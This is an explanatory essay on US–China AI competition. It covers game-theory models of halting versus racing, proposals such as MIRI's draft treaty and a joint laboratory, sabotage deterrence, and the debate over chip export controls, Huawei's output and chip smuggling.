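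AI fits this description closely. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in its neighbour's. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, and even the tests that developers publish are imprecise. Each government therefore has to guess how capable the other's AI is, and cautious planners will guess high.

Dodge and Hochberg take a harsher view from the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that arms races are about politics and that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible. On this view, the United States and China compete because they want different world orders, and AI would give each more power to create the one it wants. If fear drives the competition, inspections that reduced the fear might end it, but if the two states' aims conflict, each would cheat on a halt whenever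 it could get away with it.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. But it also discusses other kinds of cooperation, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

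### A table for two states

Suppose two states each decide once whether to halt or continue, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative. Each cell gives State A's result, then State B's.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **A continues** | +10, −10 | −2, −2 |

A state that continues alone gains a lead worth 10 and leaves its rival worse off. If both continue, neither gets ahead, and each loses 2 through the spending and the tension.

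If B halts, A gets 10 by continuing and 0 by halting. If B continues, A loses 2 by continuing and 10 by halting. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and each loses 2, although both would have preferred a joint halt, which would have left each at 0.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any numbers in the same order give the same result. Promising to halt doesn't change it, because after both states sign a treaty, each faces the same payoffs and still does better by continuing. The argument is hard to dismiss because it explains refusal without assuming that either state is malicious or stupid.

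A state that is behind may not want a joint halt. If it values staying in second place permanently at −3 and the race at −2, it would prefer the race, even if both sides would keep to the halt and inspections were perfect. To get its agreement, its rival would have to offer something else, such as access to technology or markets.

### Racing at the expense of safety

The two-state table shows why states might keep racing, but not how dangerous the race would be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that danger as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI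 works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams with enmity e chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, that is 2/5, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Their formulas give these risks for the same μ and enmity:

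| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. Knowing how capable each team is also adds to the risk, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. By this logic, the narrow gap between the best American and Chinese models raises the risk.

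Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, so that skill counts for much more than cutting corners, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many others. When μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Less enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. Halving enmity cuts the 60% risk for five teams to 20%.

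The model gives the case for refusal only indirect support. Its teams choose how much safety to give up, but they cannot choose to stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the teams also choose only once, so the model cannot show whether they would watch each other and coordinate over time. Abraham and colleagues object that it leaves out what motivates the teams to invest. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that teams that trust each other more could agree to take fewer risks than the equilibrium predicts.

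Their warning about information may not fully apply to a halt. It is about knowing how capable a rival is, whereas a halt requires knowing whether the rival has stopped. Inspectors might be able to establish that without revealing much about the rival's capability.

### What the two-state table leaves out

Real governments would face this choice repeatedly, and they could punish a state that cheated. Suppose that each state halts until it catches the other continuing, then continues for good. A state that cheats gains 10 in one round and loses 2 in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability p, cheating is worth 10 − 2p/(1 − p) in total, on average, compared with 0 for the joint halt. The halt therefore holds if p is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

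That calculation assumes that the other state notices after one round. If it takes two rounds to notice, p must be at least 91%, and if it takes five, at least 96%. A halt is still possible when detection is slow, but both states must expect to deal with each other for much longer.

Abraham and colleagues identify a problem with relying on later punishment. In their model, AGI arrives only once and ends the game. A state that expects to reach AGI soon and gain a decisive lead from it has little reason to fear what its rival will do afterwards. The threat of punishment therefore helps most while AGI still seems far off, when governments are also least likely to see a need for a halt.

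The two-state table also leaves out a disaster that would strike both sides. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prospect of superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation is the better strategy. The two sides may still not trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh study two rivals, which could be companies or states, that advance a technology at a growing risk of ruining both. While the risk is small compared with the gain, each continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is large enough, each wants to stop if the other stops.

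Even then they may fail. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, the model allows outcomes in which neither ever stops. If each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, the model allows no other outcomes, and disaster is certain. One can therefore expect states to refuse a halt without denying the danger, because distrust between them is enough to prevent one.

Governments' current behavior cannot show which of these situations they are in. While no agreement exists, a state that would gladly halt along with its rivals has the same reason to spend on computing power as one that would never halt. Thierer nonetheless treats this spending as a clear sign that governments would ignore calls for restraint.

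### Whether talk of a race causes one

A common argument against a halt is that if we don't build advanced AI, "they" will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes and disputes this argument. Repeating the argument may also encourage China to race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence and that American policy could provoke one. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Beijing may take such proposals as evidence of Washington's intentions and invest more in response, and Washington can then cite that investment as proof that it was right.

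Those who expect refusal can answer that governments judge a rival by its chips, data centres and models as well as by its speeches. Beijing has probably learned more about American intentions from the chip controls since 2022 than from any slogan. A rival that says little may also be hiding its progress. Dodge and Hochberg would add that the political conflict exists whatever words the two sides use.

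The answer convincingly counters the hope that milder language alone would end the competition. But Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to improve safety at home and seek cooperation abroad. Their argument depends on the states' choices being open to influence. In the two-state table, A's expectations about B make no difference, because A does better by continuing whatever B does. Talk of a race can cause a race only if a state would hold back when it trusted its rival to do the same, and in that case the states are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

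## The case that major states could agree to a halt

A government may be willing to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but they still need an agreement that both could sign. Campaigners, researchers and people inside AI companies have proposed several since 2023. The company insiders ask for much less than the others.

### What each proposal would stop

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement against superintelligence. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about advanced AI, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies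 signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Who would have to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories |
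| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and research leading towards superintelligence | No fixed end, possibly decades | The United States and China, then nearly every other state |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet, but it would prepare the means to slow down | Not specified | The US government, as part of an international effort |
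| Amodei's essay | Nothing outright, but models would improve more slowly | Long enough to gain perhaps a year or two | Companies in democracies, then other governments |

A 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause training, at the risk of falling behind competitors, and called on governments to step in only if the companies didn't. No leading laboratory stopped training that year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) soon proposed a treaty between states instead, drawing on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

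Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as caught in the same dilemma that others attribute to states. A government can impose one rule on all its companies, but nobody can impose one on the United States and China. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

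Amodei wants safety work to catch up while training continues. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company, and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with others, including authoritarian ones, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Beijing seems unlikely to agree, without getting something in return, to slow down while it is behind and its rivals are withholding the chips and equipment it needs to catch up.

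Critics also doubt that the industry should set the pace. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and so induces others to race.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI's proposal is the most demanding because MIRI is the most pessimistic about the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. If so, a halt that left out one capable country would fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

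Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Only the council could amend the treaty, and a technical body under it would run the monitoring. Russia could find these terms humiliating. It is the United States' equal in nuclear treaties, but here a medium-sized training run at Sberbank would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft allows the council to admit other members, and Russia would presumably demand a seat.

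#### The limit on training

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval, and inspectors check that the code uses only approved methods. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23.

GPT-4 took roughly 20 times as much compute as the cap allows, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones on that scale. The cap is this low because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap of 10^24 operations three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is more than GPT-4 used. The technical body could permit larger runs for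 purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

#### The register of chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies and university departments but very few individuals. BIS's new limit on renting to Chinese companies is about 47 times as high as this threshold.

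The figure of 16 fits the limits on training. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster exempt from registration, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the cap of 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

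China would gain much easier access to American AI chips than it has now, because sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole council, including the United States.

#### The limits on research

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would make the cap less effective. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and advances in designing and manufacturing AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. Each country would punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects.

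The research ban would hurt China more than the cap on training would. SMIC would apparently have to stop trying to catch up with TSMC, and China would remain dependent on foreign chips under a treaty that the United States could leave. The ban is also hard to enforce. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) called verifying compliance with the ban one of the plan's weak points.

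#### States that refuse or leave

Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would need permission to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometre or better technology. They could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack and destroying its data centres by military force. Members would promise in advance not to retaliate for a justified attack.

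Military force is hardly a credible way to coerce Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Denying it chips is more plausible, but only with China's help. If China joined a halt, Russia would lose its main chip supplier by staying out. Without China, the United States could do little to Russia that it has not already done.

The treaty has no end date. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This rule discourages leaving, but it also makes joining more frightening, because a government that changed its mind would lose most of its AI industry.

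Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They therefore suggest starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then adding advance notice of large training runs and trials of inspection methods, and introducing limits later.

### The two-state table with a catastrophe added

Scher argues that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over an opponent, but a superintelligence that pursued the wrong goals would kill its owner too.

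To add this danger to the two-state table, suppose that a catastrophe costs each state 100, whichever of them causes it. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if one state continues alone and 20% if both continue. Each state then has an expected loss of 15 or 20 on top of its earlier result:

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| **A continues** | −5, −25 | −22, −22 |

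If B halts, A now does worse by continuing, because a lead worth 10 is less than the expected loss of 15. The same is true of B, so neither has a reason to break a joint halt. This holds whenever the risk from one state continuing alone is above 10%.

If B continues, however, A still does better by continuing, since it loses 22 instead of 25. Halting alone would give B the lead and leave most of the danger in place. Leaving catastrophe aside, A gets −2 if both continue and −10 if only A halts, a difference of 8. When B continues, halting is therefore better for A only if a second racer adds more than 8 percentage points of risk. If the risk were 15% with one racer and 25% with two, A would do better to halt whatever B did.

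A state that is behind also has more reason to agree. In the earlier example, it preferred the race, at −2, to permanent second place, at −3. Adding the catastrophe lowers the value of the race to −22, so the state now prefers second place.

#### What each side must believe

In the new table, a joint halt and a race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. A should halt if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that B will. If the risk is lower, say 12% whether one state continues or both do, A needs to be more than 80% sure that B will halt. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. A treaty can help solve it, especially if inspections give each side early evidence that the other has stopped. In the original prisoner's dilemma, A would do better to cheat even if it had such evidence.

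Each government must also believe in the danger. If Beijing puts the risk of catastrophe from one country racing alone at 15% and Washington puts it at 5%, Washington expects to gain 5 by continuing while China halts, so Beijing's fear is not enough for a joint halt. The 10% threshold depends on the illustrative numbers. A government that counted the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 would want to keep a joint halt at any risk above 1%.

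Many researchers give estimates in this range. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the case for a halt depends on governments' own estimates, which they do not publish.

Rivals can cooperate against a danger they both recognise. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 whether their countries could set aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev said they could. An alien invasion would be obvious to both sides, but people still disagree about whether AI will become uncontrollable.

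### Earlier treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the usual precedent. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea joined and then left. These few exceptions did not ruin the treaty, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside an AI agreement could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

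MIRI's draft offers a bargain similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, with continued use of AI chips as the reward for accepting inspections. But that treaty mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, which suited Washington and Moscow, while a halt to AI research would most restrain the two countries in the lead.

Leading powers have sometimes agreed to limit their own arms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required them to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 committed the United States and the Soviet Union each to withdraw more than 4,000 nuclear warheads from deployment. Such agreements can break down when a party's interests change. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, which expired two years later. START limited weapons with no civilian use, whereas an AI cap would hold back medicine and industry along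 with weapons.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted a profitable civilian industry. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, much as MIRI proposes to restrict trade in chips. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Phasing out CFCs required a much smaller economic sacrifice than halting AI research would. Scher compares the CFC market, at about $10 billion, with Nvidia's market value of $4 trillion, but this exaggerates the difference because the first figure measures sales and the second measures the value of a company's shares. The difference in sales is still large, as Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in more than $100 billion in one quarter of 2026. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, while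 nothing comparable would replace more capable AI.

The main precedent against such an agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and secretly broke. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspections, so other governments could suspect a violation but could not reliably prove it.

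Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that their treaty would have inspectors. Inspectors could detect violations of the cap on training more easily than violations of the limits on research, because large training runs are hard to hide. A state could hide a small team working on forbidden training methods, much as the Soviet Union hid its work on anthrax.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want to end the race without stopping AI. They call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". They argue that a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the scientific progress and wealth it would bring.

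Their alternative relies on the fact that copying software costs almost nothing. If the leader always shared its best model, the other side would catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive advantage. But each country would suspect the other of keeping a better model to itself. The proposal is therefore for the United States and China to merge two of their best laboratories, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the merged laboratory enough money, talent and chips to stay ahead of everyone else. It would produce one basic model, with a version adapted to each country, and the two governments would split the computing power for running it roughly equally.

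In the two-state table, such a laboratory would remove the advantage of continuing alone. The danger of catastrophe would remain, although Goldstein and Salib expect researchers to take more care if they were not racing. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

The equal division of computing power is a more immediate obstacle. The United States has far more AI compute than China, so it would have to transfer chips or let China catch up, which is what its export controls are meant to prevent. Neither country could be certain that the other had no secret laboratory. Each would have less to gain from a secret laboratory while the joint one stayed ahead, but a government that suspected the other of running one would probably start its own. Russia would have no part in the arrangement and would have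 to trust two stronger powers working together.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage, rather than trust, can deter states from trying to dominate the world through AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any such project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the threat already exists. To make this deterrence more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

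Mutual sabotage has a clear advantage over a treaty because it can work even if a government neither trusts its rival's promises nor fears uncontrollable AI. The government only has to believe that its rival would attack before the government could benefit from a lead. In the two-state table, that expectation reduces the 10 points that a state gains by continuing alone.

AI improves gradually, so a bid for domination has no obvious starting point, unlike a nuclear attack. A government that relies on sabotage must discover a dangerous project in time and judge it correctly. If it attacks too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and if it waits too long, the model may already have been copied to other sites. Even a successful attack may only delay the project. Goldstein and Salib describe the claim that a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without a full-scale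 war as "hotly contested".

MIRI's Protective Actions depend on similar threats, but members would have agreed beforehand on what justifies an attack and promised not to retaliate. Without such an agreement, a state would probably treat the bombing of its data centre as an act of war. Ukraine's strike on the data centre at Sasovo shows that such buildings are vulnerable, but Ukraine and Russia were already at war. Sabotage would give Russia more influence than a treaty run by Washington and Beijing, since a state can attack foreign data centres without having many AI chips of its own.

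## The dispute over denying China chips or selling them

Export controls require neither China's consent, which an agreed halt would need, nor sabotage, which could start a war. The United States and its allies can simply refuse to sell. Americans on both sides of the debate over refusing mostly want to keep their country ahead in AI. One side wants to deny China advanced chips so that it can train and run fewer strong models. The other would sell it somewhat older chips to earn revenue and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

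### The case for denial

The number of chips in a country limits how many large models its companies can train, how many experiments they can run beforehand and how many customers they can serve. Chips are what China lacks most, so the conservative Heritage Foundation asks in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* why a country that is winning should give its main adversary "the exact thing it needs to catch up".

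If exporters had used all their 2026 licenses for H200s, and Beijing had let the chips in, China would have received about twice as much computing power as Huawei alone supplies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's other customers would still have received about 13 times as much as China. Supporters of denying China chips stress the doubling, while supporters of sales can reply that a 13-to-1 lead is still enormous.

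Nvidia wanted to sell China more powerful chips than the H200. In 2025 Trump said he might allow a version of its newer Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that such a chip would have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20, the weak chip Nvidia was then allowed to sell. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. The administration never agreed to the Blackwell sale, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

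In Congress, members of both parties treat the US lead over China as a matter of national security. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be allowed to use American AI against the United States. Supporters of chip sales would be unlikely to disagree with her, but they dispute which chips would make a military difference.

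A lead in chips also gains time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects China to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, but he wrote in January 2026 that this would take many years and that sales would give China "a big boost during that time", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). His company competes with Chinese developers, so he too has an interest in the matter. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports the controls but likewise expects them "at best" to slow and disrupt China's efforts.

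### The case for selling

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued for years for selling chips to China, and he did so again before Congress in December 2026.

Huang argues that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from its Chinese rivals, which will use the money to improve their chips and then compete with Nvidia abroad. If Chinese developers keep writing their software for Nvidia's chips, switching will be expensive. The investor Louis-Vincent Gave compared this strategy to a drug dealer's, since Nvidia would first "hook" China and America would then have power over it. Huang accepts that national security sets some limits on sales. But he put China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", The Korea Times reports.

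The Trump administration has defended sales on similar grounds, as BIS did when it relaxed the rule on the H200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason in 2025, when China had cut off exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets. He said that the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to restart those shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. This is an argument for trading chips for goods that American industry cannot do without, and it holds even if sales do nothing to keep China dependent.

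The dependence argument works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent on American chips, and a government that holds H200s back from them is unlikely to do that. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an essay on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes an earlier Chinese ban on Nvidia purchases as a sign that China no longer needs American chips. Its example is a DeepSeek model trained on 1,000 Huawei chips, which is weak evidence because frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands. Beijing may also accept a shortage now in order to build up Huawei.

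A ban on Nvidia would help Huawei sell and produce more chips if Huawei lacked customers. But the Institute for Progress argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for the customers it has, because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. As long as that is true, an H200 sold to China adds to China's total supply and barely reduces Huawei's output. Once Huawei can expand freely, an H200 would more often replace a Huawei chip, and Huang's argument that controls help Huawei would be stronger. The equipment controls, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June were crucial to the American lead, delay that expansion.

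Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that export controls should remain because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. If China could soon make equivalent chips, refusing to sell it American ones would achieve little. Some of his readers draw the opposite conclusion, including Tom's Hardware, which reasons in *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* that the case for controls weakens if Huawei can't catch up.

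The loss of revenue matters little while Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere, but it would matter more if demand fell. Chinese commentators see a longer-term risk. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, said that closer attention to export rules might gradually erode Nvidia's competitive edge, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

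### Counting China's share of compute

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which starts from chip companies' reported sales and assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Including smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points, by Epoch AI's median estimate. That explains much of the gap between the 5% and the 10% that Epoch AI gets from customs records and Chinese production.

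In February 2026, the bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) still gave China's share as 15%, the figure from the 2025 survey of large chip clusters. Surprisingly, this is the highest estimate, even though such a survey misses clusters that researchers cannot identify, which would normally make China's share too low. Timing explains part of the difference, since Epoch AI finds that China's share has fallen over the years. The world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so China's share can fall even if it adds many chips every year.

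### What Huawei can make

Huawei's output is most of what China would have left if nobody sold it any chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips Huawei will make in 2026 from the memory it can get:

| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
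| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these 1.5 million chips need foreign memory. Half use slower memory, which suits them mainly to the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the user's text. That stage requires a lot of calculation but relatively little memory access. Writing the answer requires less calculation but more frequent memory access, so Huawei reserves its scarce fast memory for the chips that do it.

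Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but as memory becomes less scarce, Huawei's processors will hold the company back. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026. Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power would be almost 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 but its advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, leaving its total about 100 times Huawei's.

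Huawei's processors are improving slowly because SMIC lacks ASML's best machines, which will probably limit it to the transistor density of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. Huawei can put more silicon in each package instead, but larger packages cost more and fail more often. Its first chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, should arrive at the end of 2028.

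The gap shrank for a time after 2018. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip was roughly ten times as fast as the best Chinese one that year, and later only three times as fast. It is now nearly seven times as fast, and Epoch AI expects it to be 17.5 times as fast next year. Some of that jump may come from comparing the chips on 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's newest designs handle unusually fast.

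Peak speed also understates how good Huawei's chips are for some work. If an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it delivers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system, but it has not published measurements of how well they communicate.

Software is a bigger problem for Huawei today. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Yet Epoch AI's analysis also gives Huang some support. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to adapt their models to Huawei's, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software and its next designs. Nvidia gained much of its advantage this way. The effect is still small, but selling chips to China would weaken it.

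Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least six times all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. The controls would be a success for someone who mainly wants America to stay ahead, but they would only delay China from reaching a level of AI that someone else might consider dangerous in any country's hands.

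### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the quantity each handles and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass them, which gives a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI's overall estimate of 660,000 is a weighted combination of the two.

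The first method's estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because that is roughly the rate for tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected about as often as tax evasion. Combining the two methods gives a narrower range than either gives alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

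Other researchers have arrived at lower figures, though within the same range. The Center for a New American Security, in a paper announced by CNAS (2025), made an estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The medians below are in H100-equivalents:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

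ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates aren't independent. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, faster models. Trade statistics offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain this difference, but the difference alone doesn't prove it.

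Huang used to deny that any chips were being diverted to China. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, quoted by WXXI News, Huang acknowledged under oath on 1 December 2026 that some American AI chips had been diverted there, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's.

A single failure at TSMC may have given China more computing power than all this smuggling. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the company made about 3 million dies for Huawei in breach of the controls, with the combined computing power of roughly 1 million H100s. China's current strength in AI therefore owes a good deal to chips that the controls should have stopped.

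### Rented chips and signs of shortage

Chinese developers can use more compute than any of these estimates suggests, because they also rent American chips abroad. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud companies apparently do not tell even the US government how much compute these developers rent.

The reaction to the remote-access rule of November 2026 suggests that renting chips mattered. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Chinese executives have reason to exaggerate when they hope to influence Washington and to keep quiet when Beijing is promoting Chinese chips, so prices and purchases are probably better evidence than their statements.

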